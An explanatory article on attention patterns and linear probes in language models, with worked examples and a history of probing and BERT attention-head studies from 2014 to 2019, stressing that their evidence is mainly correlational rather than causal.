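# Attention patterns and linear probes in language models: what they revealed and why their evidence is mainly correlational

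## Attention weights, activations and probes explained

Attention-pattern analysis and linear probing were the first widely used methods for studying the inside of a language model, a neural network that predicts text, and researchers still rely on both. An attention pattern is a table of numbers that the model computes as it runs. It gives the weight that each piece of the text carries when the model updates every other piece. A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train afterwards on the model's internal numbers to test whether those numbers predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech or the truth of a statement.

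Attention patterns and linear probes are used to observe what is present in a model while it runs, but on their own they do not establish what the output depended on. Most of the debate about them concerns this gap, and following it requires some knowledge of how attention weights, activations and probes work.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. The vector that the model computes for a token at a given layer is that token's activation at that layer. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). Their translation model had 512 numbers per token and six layers in each of its two halves. GPT-3, which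 OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, and large models can use tens of thousands of numbers per token.

A layer does not overwrite the vector it receives. It computes something from it and adds the result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, one layer does the following:

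$$h' = h_{\text{old}} + \text{Attn}(h_{\text{old}}), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

Attn is attention, which moves information between tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

Each layer adds its output to the stream, so information that an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if no later layer uses it. Attention also mixes in information from other tokens, so after a few layers the vector at the token "cat" describes more than that word.

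### One attention head on three tokens

Each layer's attention component has several heads that run in parallel. The base version of BERT, the Google model that most of the early studies examined, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, for a total of 144.

A head multiplies the activation of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that token $j$ receives when the head updates token $i$ depends on how well the query of $i$ matches the key of $j$. The output for token $i$ is then a weighted sum of the values:

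$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $q_i \cdot k_j$ is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up the results), and $d_k$ is the number of entries in the key vector. The first formula is a softmax, which makes every score positive and divides by the total, so the weights for one token sum to 1. Vaswani and colleagues divided by the square root of $d_k$ because they suspected that dot products of vectors with many entries grow so large that the softmax hardly responds to small changes, which stalls learning.

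Take the text "The cat slept" and let the head update "slept". Suppose the query of "slept" is (1, 1, 1, 1), and the keys are (1, −1, 0, 0) for "The", (1, 1, 1, 1) for "cat" and (1, 1, 0, 0) for "slept". The dot products are 0, 4 and 2. Dividing by $\sqrt{4} = 2$ gives 0, 2 and 1, and the exponentials of these are 1, 7.39 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. The weights are therefore 0.090, 0.665 and 0.245. If the values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is

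$$0.090\,(1,0) + 0.665\,(0,1) + 0.245\,(1,1) = (0.335,\ 0.910).$$

A fourth matrix stretches this result back to full length, and the head adds it to the residual stream of "slept".

Doing the same for each token gives the attention pattern. With a query of (1, 0, 1, 0) for "cat", a generative model would produce this one:

| Token that the head updates | Weight on "The" | Weight on "cat" | Weight on "slept" |
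|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.378 | 0.622 | 0 |
| slept | 0.090 | 0.665 | 0.245 |

The zeros come from a mask. A generative model, such as the GPT models, learns to predict the next token, so no position may use information from later ones. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that the model adds minus infinity to the scores of all later tokens before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero. BERT has no such mask because it is trained to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. With the same queries and keys, a BERT-type head would give "cat" the weights 0.274, 0.452 and 0.274. In a generative model, the activation at "cat" is the same whatever follows, so a probe for a property of the whole sentence has to use a late token's activation, usually the last.

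Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, call attention "naturally interpretable" because a weight shows how much one word counts in computing the next representation of another. This is correct, but the weights describe only half of what a head does. Queries and keys determine which tokens the head draws on, while the value and output matrices determine what it takes from them and writes to its output. Elhage and colleagues show that these two operations are entirely separable. In the example, changing the value vector of "cat" to (0, 0) would leave every weight in the table unchanged, but the head would no longer move anything from "cat" to "slept". This became a central point in the later dispute over attention as explanation.

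### What a linear probe is

Probing involves two models, which researchers train at different times. The first is the language model, already finished. The researcher runs labelled texts through it and saves the activations $h$ at some layer, each with its label $z$: noun or verb, say, or true or false. The second is the probe, which learns to predict $z$ from $h$. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave the linear version its standard form:

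$$\hat{z} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

$W$ and $b$ are the only numbers that training adjusts. For a yes-or-no property the formula shrinks to a single weight vector $w$ and a probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)})$. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all examples of

$$-\,[\,z \log p + (1 - z)\log(1 - p)\,].$$

Suppose $h = (0.5, 1)$, $w = (-1, 3)$ and $b = -1$. Then $w \cdot h + b = 1.5$ and $p = 0.82$. The loss on this example is 0.20 if the label is 1 and 1.70 if the label is 0, and training will shift $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss. Because this loss is convex, it has no misleading local minima, so two researchers with the same data should get probes that perform alike.

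The language model stays frozen while the probe is trained, so it runs exactly as it would without the probe. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The comparison captures the method's strength, which is that the measurement cannot disturb the model. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method's main weakness to the same separation. Once the researcher has saved the activations, the experiment no longer involves the model's original task, so the probe's score can't be used to tell whether the model uses the information the probe found.

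The probe is restricted to a weighted sum because a more powerful classifier might work out the property itself from scattered clues, and we would then learn more about the classifier than about the model from its success. A linear probe tests for information in a convenient form, so its failure does not show that the information is missing. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph of a lion printed as raw computer code, which contains all the information but which no one could read in time to act on it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites non-linear probes that recover sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear ones, across several languages.

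### Observation and intervention

A probe's accuracy measures a correlation between activations and labels. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, classify such evidence using Judea Pearl's "causal ladder". Its rungs, from lowest to highest, are association (does A go along with B?), intervention (does changing A change B?) and counterfactuals (for this particular input, would changing A have changed B?).

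If the activations at some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a harmful request, then refusal is decodable at that layer. The layer may not cause the refusal, though, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal. An experimenter who overwrites the activations and finds that refusals change has causal evidence, at least for the prompts tested.

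*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) builds on a formal account in which an intervention holds a variable at a fixed value, overriding the rule that normally sets it, while the rest of the system runs as usual. Neural networks suit this unusually well because experimenters can read and set every number in them exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Three kinds of intervention recur in the literature.

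- **Ablation** removes a component or a direction, for instance by setting a head's output to zero or to its average, or by subtracting from an activation everything that lies along a probe's weight vector.
- **Activation patching** replaces an activation with the one that the model computed at the same place on another input.
- **Steering** adds a chosen vector $v$, scaled by a strength $\alpha$, to the activations: $h + \alpha v$.

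Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, inserts some of them into the run on the Colosseum prompt, and checks whether "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome". Ablating the same activations would be a less specific test, because it would also remove the information that the text is English and that it states a fact about a place.

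### Four claims of rising strength

A report that a model "represents" a property can mean several things, and it helps to keep four of them apart.

1. The property is decodable: a probe predicts it from activations better than a suitable baseline.
2. The probe reads that property, and not a confound, meaning something else that varies with it.
3. The model uses the property: altering it inside the model changes the output in the expected way.
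4. Researchers know how the computation works: which parts produce the information, which parts take it up, and what they do with it.

Decodability needs only accuracy on fresh data and a fair comparison. The comparison matters more than one might think, since Belinkov notes that probes recover a good deal even from networks with random weights. To rule out a confound, researchers need data in which the property and its likely stand-ins come apart. (Control tasks, which give each word a random label, check for a separate fault, namely that the probe has memorised its vocabulary.)

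Showing that a model uses a component or a piece of information requires an intervention, and a negative result from one is weaker evidence than a positive result. Some heads do little until another head is disabled, then take over its function. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which these backup heads made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so ablating an important head can make it look minor.

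Explaining how a network computes its output requires the most evidence. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this standard with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z. To test this, the experimenter runs the network on (1, 2, 3) but replaces the activation at that location with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and a matching test succeeds for z, the experimenter knows what each location holds and what the network does with it. Researchers can seldom run such a complete check on real language models.

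Published work often blurs these levels. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence. They call this a potential gap because researchers may use a verb such as "encodes" only by convention.

### A toy model

A toy model can show the difference between information that is decodable from a model's internal state and information that the model uses. Its internal state is a pair (a, b), where each number is +1 or −1, and its output is the sign of a.

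| State (a, b) | Probe for b | Output | Output after flipping b | Output after flipping a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1) | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (+1, −1) | −1 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| (−1, +1) | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |

A linear probe with weights (0, 1) decodes b with 100% accuracy. There is no confound, because the state contains b and b varies independently of a. Yet flipping b changes no output in any row, so it would be wrong to conclude from the probe's accuracy that the model relies on b. Geiger and colleagues make the same argument formally, using a small network built so that some information can be decoded by a probe but plays no causal role.

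This can also happen in real models. Suppose a generative language model has read "The cat slept". A probe on the last layer's activation at "cat" may well detect a noun. But no attention layer remains to carry information from that position to "slept", so the activation cannot affect the next word. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found a similar case in experiments on image models that count objects. Probes on the final layer's object tokens recovered the count accurately, though patching those tokens did not affect the prediction. In the middle layers, patching object tokens flipped predictions, but probes recovered little of the count.

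*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) examines a language-model probe that sorts statements into true and false. The experiment split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Features selected for both their closeness to the probe's weight vector and how they activate flipped the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as features selected for closeness alone. A probe's weights therefore do not reliably show which features drive a model's behaviour, even when the probe works well.

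A small change to the toy model produces a confound. Suppose the state stores only a, the output is still the sign of a, and b is a fact about the text that the model never stores but that equals a in 95% of the data. A probe trained to predict b can do no better than return a, which scores 95%. If b is +1 in half of the texts, guessing would score 50%, so comparing the probe with that baseline doesn't reveal that it is reading a instead of b. An intervention doesn't reveal this either, because the probe can only have found the direction of a. Flipping the state along that direction flips the output every time, and the experimenter would report that the model uses b. The error shows up in the remaining 5% of the data, where a and b differ and the probe is always wrong. On a test set where a and b agree only half the time, the probe's accuracy falls to 50%.

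## First attention maps and first probes, 2014 to 2018

Attention maps and probes are older than the transformer. They grew out of work on recurrent networks, which process a text one word at a time and update a vector, the hidden state, at each step. The two common types, the LSTM (long short-term memory) and the GRU (gated recurrent unit), have gates that control how much of the old state they keep at each update. By 2014 these networks could translate whole sentences, but it was hard to tell from their hidden states how they did it.

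### Why attention looked like a free explanation

In early translation networks, an encoder compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length vector, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. These networks translated long sentences poorly. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) instead kept one vector $h_j$ for every source word. Before producing each target word, the decoder scores every $h_j$ against its own previous state, using a small network trained with the rest of the model. A softmax turns the scores into weights, and the decoder uses the weighted sum of the $h_j$. A transformer head also applies a softmax and takes a weighted sum, but it computes its scores from queries and keys.

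On English-to-French translation, the model scored 26.75 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The same kind of network without attention scored 17.82.

Bahdanau and his co-authors trained their model on pairs of sentences, with no information about which words correspond. When they plotted the attention weights as a grid, the largest weights still fell roughly where a bilingual reader would have put them. For "European Economic Area", which becomes "zone économique européenne", the weight jumped ahead to "Area" for "zone" and then moved back one word at a time. For the "l'" of "l'homme", it covered both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun. The paper printed four such maps, three of them picked at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words without unknown vocabulary. Random selection guards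 against cherry-picking, but the evidence is limited to four sentences judged by eye.

Bahdanau and colleagues took the attention weights to show which source positions "were considered more important" for each target word. This reading understandably caught on. The weights are positive and sum to 1, they refer to words instead of unlabeled numbers, and they require no extra computation. Translation researchers were also used to older phrase-based systems, which built each target phrase from one identifiable source phrase, so the link between the two did explain the output. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) calls it "tempting" to interpret attention matrices in the same way.

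However, a weight in the neural model applies to the vector $h_j$, which, like a transformer's activations, describes more than word $j$. The vector joins the states of two recurrent networks, one that has run forwards through the sentence to word $j$ and one that has run backwards to it from the end. It therefore covers the whole sentence, with an emphasis on the words near word $j$.

Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, checked attention maps against fast-align, a statistical tool that infers word correspondences from large collections of translated text. For each output word, they tested whether the source word with the highest attention weight was the one fast-align had linked to it. They also added up the attention weight on the linked words.

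| Translation direction | Highest weight on the linked word | Share of weight on linked words |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 14.9% | 16.0% |
| English to German | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| Czech to English | 78.0% | 63.3% |
| English to Czech | 76.1% | 59.7% |
| Russian to English | 72.5% | 65.0% |
| English to Russian | 73.4% | 64.1% |

In Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English example, the whole attention map seemed to have shifted by one position, although the system translated well. They knew of no intuitive explanation. They regarded the case as an outlier, but had seen equally large divergences with other training data. The decoder may have picked up a word's content from the adjacent word's vector, since each vector also encodes information about the surrounding words.

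Not every mismatch is a fault, because a decoder translating a verb may benefit from drawing on the subject and object too, and fast-align makes its own mistakes. The comparison does show that a good translation model can have attention weights that look wrong to a human reader. Neither the maps nor the match scores could show whether the model's output depended on the highly weighted words.

### Classifiers on word and sentence vectors

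Hidden states were harder to read than attention maps. Researchers usually judged a set of vectors by using it in a larger task and checking whether the results improved, but they learned little this way about what the vectors contained. According to Belinkov, Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) were perhaps the first to train classifiers on the vectors themselves. They used static word vectors, which are the same in every sentence, to predict grammatical properties and aspects of meaning.

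Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) studied the hidden states of a translation network to see how much syntax it had learned. Unlike some earlier translation systems, it had no syntax built in. They used logistic regression, a linear probe, to predict properties such as the tense of the main verb. It is unclear whether the same verbs appeared in both the training and test data. If they did, the probe could have recognised familiar verbs instead of tense.

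In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier with one hidden layer to predict, from vectors representing whole sentences, how long a sentence is, whether it contains a given word, and which of two words comes first. They used 200,000 Wikipedia sentences, 150,000 of them to train the classifier. They compared sentence vectors from an LSTM trained to reproduce its input with plain averages of the word vectors.

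The length task had eight bands, and always guessing the commonest one would score 20.1%. With enough dimensions the LSTM vectors gave 82% to 87%. The averages gave 45% to 65%, which is odd, because averaging divides out the number of words. Swapping every word for a random one hardly lowered the score, so the probe was not relying on words typical of long sentences. The answer lay in the length of the average vector itself. If $n$ word vectors scatter independently around zero with mean squared length $\sigma^2$, then

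$$\mathbb{E}\left\| \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \right\|^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

By this formula, the average of 20 word vectors typically has half the norm of the average of 5. Averaging alone therefore made sentence length decodable, without any training to encode it.

On the word-order task, LSTM vectors with 1,000 dimensions reached 91%, against 50% for guessing. Averaged word vectors reached 70%, even though "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" have the same average. Adi and colleagues then withheld the sentence vector and gave the classifier only the two words. The score for averages dropped by about 3 points, so the classifier had achieved most of the 70% by learning general habits of English word order. The LSTM score fell much further, which is good evidence that the LSTM vectors did encode order.

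### A probe at every layer

Alain and Bengio put a separate linear probe at every layer of image networks and compared the probes' errors. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the error fell at almost every step, from 99% on the input to 31% at the last block. Later layers can't contain more information about the photograph than the earlier ones they are computed from, so the error fell only because the later layers arrange that information in a way that is easier for a linear probe to use.

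They also deliberately built a bad network, with 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. It trained successfully, and its overall error gave no sign of a problem, but the probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the bypassed half.

These probes predicted the same classes as the network, so the property they tested for almost certainly mattered to the network's task. Alain and Bengio noted that other labels would work too, and language researchers nearly always used them. *LPASS* (2025), a paper on detecting security flaws in code, still describes a probe after each layer as the typical arrangement for large language models, and gives the example of predicting how many lines a piece of code has.

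### Ten tasks, and good scores from untrained networks

*What you can cram into a single \$&!#\*, vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) turned probing into a standard benchmark. The benchmark has ten tasks, each with 100,000 training sentences and 10,000 test sentences, and controls for confounds more carefully than earlier work. In the tense task, for example, no main verb form appears in both training and test data. The main classifier was a small non-linear network, but logistic regression did nearly as well on most tasks. The scores below, in per cent, are for one type of LSTM encoder, before any training and after training on English-to-French translation.

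| Task | Guessing | Averaged word vectors | Untrained encoder | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Subject singular or plural | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Has someone replaced a word? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |

A probe for the main verb's tense scored 89.5% on the network trained to translate and 89.2% on the same network before training, so the high score is little evidence that translation taught the network about tense. A probe can do very well on this task without locating the main verb, because in 95.2% of the test sentences the main verb has the tense that is most common in the sentence as a whole. Training raised the score on the phrase-sequence task by ten points, but lowered it from 88.8% to 58.3% on identifying which of 1,000 words a sentence contained.

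The "untrained" encoder took as input word vectors already trained on other text, which gave it some advantage. That advantage cannot explain its result on the replaced-word task, where averages of the same vectors barely beat guessing. Conneau and colleagues suspected that the network's design was responsible, but could not say how.

*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) removed that help and also randomized the word vectors. Its probe, again non-linear, assigned one of 45 part-of-speech tags to each word, using about 50,000 labelled newspaper sentences. Zhang and Bowman repeated the experiment with 1% of the probe's training data.

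| Source of the prediction | Accuracy, all training data | Accuracy, 1% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Each word's most frequent tag | 89.9% | 81.8% |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7% | 74.5% |
| Trained language model, best layer | 96.9% | 94.8% |

When the probe had plenty of labelled examples, the random, untrained network came within about three points of the trained one, but with few examples it fell below the simple rule of giving each word its most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising word combinations. A random network blends neighbouring words into each state without destroying them, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations go with which tag. To test this, they trained classifiers to identify a neighbouring word from the hidden state, and the classifiers did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one.

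The trained networks preserved less information about individual neighbouring words than the untrained ones and still gave better tags, so they must have learned something about grammar. But training raised accuracy only from 93.7% to 96.9%, and reporting only the second figure would have made the gain look much larger. The suspicion that probes memorise led in 2019 to a measure called selectivity.

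### The case for linear probes

Despite these warnings, many researchers took a good probe score as evidence about how a network works. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) stated this idea most clearly in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They argued that if a probe can accurately predict a quantity from the hidden states, the network is computing that quantity. They preferred linear probes because a more complex one might, in words that Belinkov quotes, infer "features that are not actually used by the network", which implies that the features a linear probe finds are used.

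They trained GRUs with 15 hidden units to evaluate nested sums such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), and compared two strategies a network might follow. A recursive strategy solves the innermost bracket first, so after the 3 it should hold −1. A cumulative strategy keeps a running total for the whole expression, so at the same point it should hold 5 − 2 + 3 = 6. Linear probes trained on the best network's states predicted the cumulative values with a correlation of 0.95 over 5,000 expressions of nine numbers each. The correlation for the recursive values was 0.52.

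Comparing two specific hypotheses is a harder test than beating chance. Hupkes and colleagues also had a fair case for using linear probes in this network, because its output layer was linear and could have extracted any information the probe did. But a network may not use information that a probe can extract from it, as the toy model with the unused number b illustrated.

Some evidence already suggested that a probe's performance need not match the model's. Belinkov cites a 2017 report by Vanmassenhove, Du and Way of such a mismatch in a translation model. *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018) examined a network trained to supply grammatical suffixes in Basque. Non-linear probes could largely recover the information needed for the right suffix even on words where the network chose a wrong one.

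### Editing hidden states with a probe

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tested the belief directly. They studied subject-verb agreement in an existing LSTM language model, for example whether it gives "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest" after "An official estimate issued in 2003". The difficult sentences have a noun of the other grammatical number between the subject and the verb.

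They first trained probes to predict from the hidden states whether the main verb was singular or plural. On sentences where the model went on to prefer the correct verb, the probe on the upper layer's hidden state averaged 90% accuracy. Where the model preferred the wrong verb, it averaged 62%. The gap was already there at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so that was where they intervened:

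1. Run the model up to and including the subject, then pause.
2. Apply the probes to the hidden state and the memory cell (the LSTM's longer-term store) in both layers, and measure each probe's error against the correct label.
3. Compute the gradient of that error with respect to the activations, and move the activations a small step in the direction that reduces it.
4. Resume the run and compare the probabilities of the two verb forms.

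In symbols, with $\mathcal{L}$ for the probe's error, the edit is

$$h' = h - \eta\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h}, \qquad \eta = 0.5.$$

For a logistic probe with weights $w$, prediction $p$ and correct label $z$, the gradient is $(p - z)\,w$. The edit therefore moves the activation along the probe's weight vector, and by more when the prediction is further from the label. In the earlier worked example, where $h = (0.5, 1)$, $w = (-1, 3)$ and $p = 0.82$, one step towards the label 1 gives $h' = (0.41, 1.27)$ and raises $p$ to 0.92.

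The edit raised accuracy on the agreement test from 78.1% to 85.4% for natural sentences, and from 70.7% to 75.6% for nonsense versions, which keep the grammar but replace the words with random ones of the same type. It barely changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on a small corpus. In the "estimate" sentence, it reversed the model's preference for the wrong form "suggest" over "suggests", mostly by lowering the log-probability of "suggest" from −5.70 to −6.44. The log-probability of "suggests" only moved from −5.75 to −5.69.

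Giulianelli and colleagues concluded that probes can find features the network actually uses. Their evidence was of a new kind for the field because they had changed something inside the model and seen the output change as a result. The edit also changed gate values they had not edited directly, and its effect lasted through the following words, so later steps of the computation were responding to it.

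However, the test set has only 41 natural sentences, so the gain of 7.3 points amounts to three more correct sentences, 35 instead of 32. The gain of 18 points on the 369 nonsense sentences is stronger evidence. The paper reports no comparison with a step of equal size in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the gain depended on the probe. Even though the procedure supplied the right answer at the subject, accuracy on the natural sentences reached only 85.4%. The model still chose the wrong verb in six of them, so either the step was too small or the choice also depended on something the probes had not found. The experiment also did not test what happens when this information is removed, which later researchers tried.

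## What BERT's attention heads appeared to do, 2019

The translation networks of 2014 produced one attention map per sentence pair. BERT, which Google released in 2018, produces 144 for every text, one from each attention head. It was trained on 3.3 billion tokens of English to fill in hidden words and to judge whether one passage follows another. Users then usually fine-tune it, which means training it further on a labelled task such as spotting paraphrases. Nothing in BERT's training assigns a role to any head, but in 2019 several research groups looked for heads that had acquired a recognisable grammatical role. Others removed heads to find out how many a model needs.

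### Scoring a head as a classifier

Clark and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 random segments of Wikipedia, each up to 128 tokens long, and saved every head's attention pattern. Some heads were easy to describe without referring to grammar. Four heads put more than half of their attention, on average, on the previous token, and five did the same for the next token. Others, mostly in the lower layers, spread their attention broadly, typically giving any single word at most 10%.

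Clark and colleagues tested the heads for grammar on Wall Street Journal sentences with marked dependencies, the links between each word and the word that governs it. In "She ate the cake", "cake" depends on "ate" as its direct object, and "the" depends on "cake" as its determiner. They treated each head as a ready-made classifier whose prediction for a given word is the other word that receives the largest weight. Because BERT splits about 8% of the words into several tokens, they first merged each word's tokens by adding the weights to them and averaging the weights from them. They left out BERT's special tokens, scored every head in both directions (from the dependent word to the governing word and the reverse), and reported the best head for each relation. The baseline was the best fixed offset, such as "always choose the word two places to the left". The accuracies below are in per cent.

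| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner ("the" in "the cake") | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Direct object ("cake" in "ate the cake") | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Possessive ("her" in "her cake") | 80.5 | 47.7 |
| Object of a preposition ("oven" in "in the oven") | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective ("stale" in "stale cake") | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun modifier ("chocolate" in "chocolate cake") | 70.4 | 70.2 |
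| Subject ("she" in "she ate") | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| All relations together | 34.5 | 26.3 |

One head finds the right noun for 70.4% of noun modifiers, but always choosing the next word does equally well, so this score is no evidence that the head tracks grammar. Determiners are a better test because their distance from the noun varies, as in "the cake" and "the stale cake", and the best head handles both nearly every time. The paper's main claim covers determiners, direct objects, possessives and objects of prepositions, and in all four the best head beats the baseline by more than 30 points. No single head comes close to covering syntax as a whole, since the best one reaches only 34.5%, compared with 26.3% for always choosing the next word.

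Clark and colleagues ran the same kind of test on coreference, the task of finding the earlier phrase that a word such as "her" refers to. One head chose a correct earlier mention 65% of the time. Picking the nearest mention scored 27%, and picking the nearest one with the same main word scored 52%. A simple rule-based system, which looked for an exact match first, then the same main word, then agreement in number, gender and person, scored 69%. The head did about as well as these rules, which is surprising for a by-product of training to fill in hidden words.

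### Picking the best of 144 heads

With 144 heads and two directions there are 288 candidates for each relation, and Clark and colleagues mention no separate data for choosing among them. The winner's score will therefore be partly luck. Suppose that all the candidates had the same true accuracy $p$ and that the data held $n$ examples. Their scores would scatter with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

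and the best of 288 independent candidates would on average land a little under 2.9 standard deviations above $p$. For $p = 0.4$ and $n = 1{,}000$, that is a bonus of about 4.4 points. For $n = 100$ it is about 14. Luck of this kind can't produce a lead of 40 points on a common relation, but it could easily produce a small lead on a rare one.

Two other choices also made the heads look better. The published table lists the ten most common relations plus five more on which heads do well, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that BERT only slightly improves on the baseline for many relations. They also counted the best head for possessives as correct when it linked the "'s" to "cake" in phrases such as "Anna's cake", although the annotation links "Anna" to "cake".

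Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, repeated the exercise on a larger BERT with 384 heads and on a related model, RoBERTa. They also ran it on a BERT with random weights, which directly measures what selection alone can achieve. They ignored the direction of each link and again reported percentages.

| Relation | Trained BERT, best head | Best fixed offset | Random BERT, best head |
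|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 |
| Clause as subject | 48.1 | 25.9 | 22.2 |

The best of 384 untrained heads scores far below the fixed offset on the common relations, so the strong results of both studies reflect something BERT learned. The last row, for clauses as subjects, is less reliable. All the published figures for this relation are multiples of 1/27, which suggests that the test set contains only 27 examples. After BERT was fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another, the best head's score on the relation rose from 48.1% to 63.0%. Htut and colleagues took this, together with a gain on adverbial clauses, as a sign that such fine-tuning helps with long-distance links. But on 27 examples, the rise is only four more correct answers.

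They also tried to extract a complete sentence tree from a single head by treating its attention weights as link strengths and computing the tree with the highest total. Even when given the true root of each sentence, this method produced trees that were not substantially better than those from a rule that attaches each word to its neighbour. They concluded that BERT has heads that specialise in single relations, but no head that captures the full structure of a sentence.

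Even the specialized heads may follow a simpler rule than their labels suggest. Beating a fixed-offset baseline rules out only one kind of shortcut. A head that attended from a noun to the nearest verb on its left would also beat that baseline on direct objects, without representing objects at all. This rule fails in a sentence such as "He gave the child who cried a sweet", where "sweet" is the object of "gave" but the nearest verb is "cried". Neither study analyzed such cases separately.

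Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, measured how often the same attention heads favour both nearby tokens and grammatically related ones. For each role, they divided a head's average weight on the relevant tokens by its average weight on all tokens, and assigned the head that role only if the mean of this ratio over 1,000 texts was significantly above 3. Across four fine-tuned models, 71% of the heads that qualified for a grammatical role also qualified as "local", meaning that they favoured tokens within two places. The significance test also rejected some heads whose average exceeded 3 only because of a few extreme sentences.

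### Reading syntax from all the heads at once

If each head covers a few relations at best, a sentence's structure might still be recoverable from all of them together. To test this, Clark and colleagues trained a probe whose inputs were attention weights instead of activations. It estimates the probability that word $i$ governs word $j$ as

$$p(i \mid j) \propto \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{144} w_k\,\alpha^k_{ij} + u_k\,\alpha^k_{ji}\right),$$

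where $\alpha^k_{ij}$ is the weight that word $j$ receives when head $k$ updates word $i$. Training sets only $w_k$ and $u_k$, one number per head and direction. This probe found the right governing word 61% of the time. A second version let $w_k$ and $u_k$ depend on the two words, using static word vectors, and reached 77%.

The second version of the probe can learn a good deal from the words alone, because "the" nearly always depends on a noun. A small network given only the word vectors and the distance between the words scored 58%, so BERT's attention added 19 points. Clark and colleagues also tried the probe on a BERT with random weights in its layers, but its score of 30% is a much weaker baseline.

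Dependency structure is decodable from BERT's attention weights, which is one of the four claims set out earlier. Clark and colleagues claimed no more than this. They wrote that they wanted to understand what the model had learned, and that finding a head that follows a grammatical relation is important even if the model does not always use it for a given task.

### Five recurring patterns

Much of BERT's attention appeared to have little to do with grammar. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT* (2019), Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues sorted about 400 attention maps by hand into five types and trained an image classifier to sort the rest. The types were vertical stripes (almost every token attends mainly to the same few tokens), diagonals (tokens attend to the previous or next token), a mixture of these two, blocks (attention is spread within one of two sentences), and "heterogeneous"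 maps with no fixed shape. They reasoned that the heterogeneous maps were the most likely to contain grammatical information. These made up 32% to 61% of the total, depending on the task. They present this as an upper bound on the share of maps that contain such information, since an irregular map need not mean anything.

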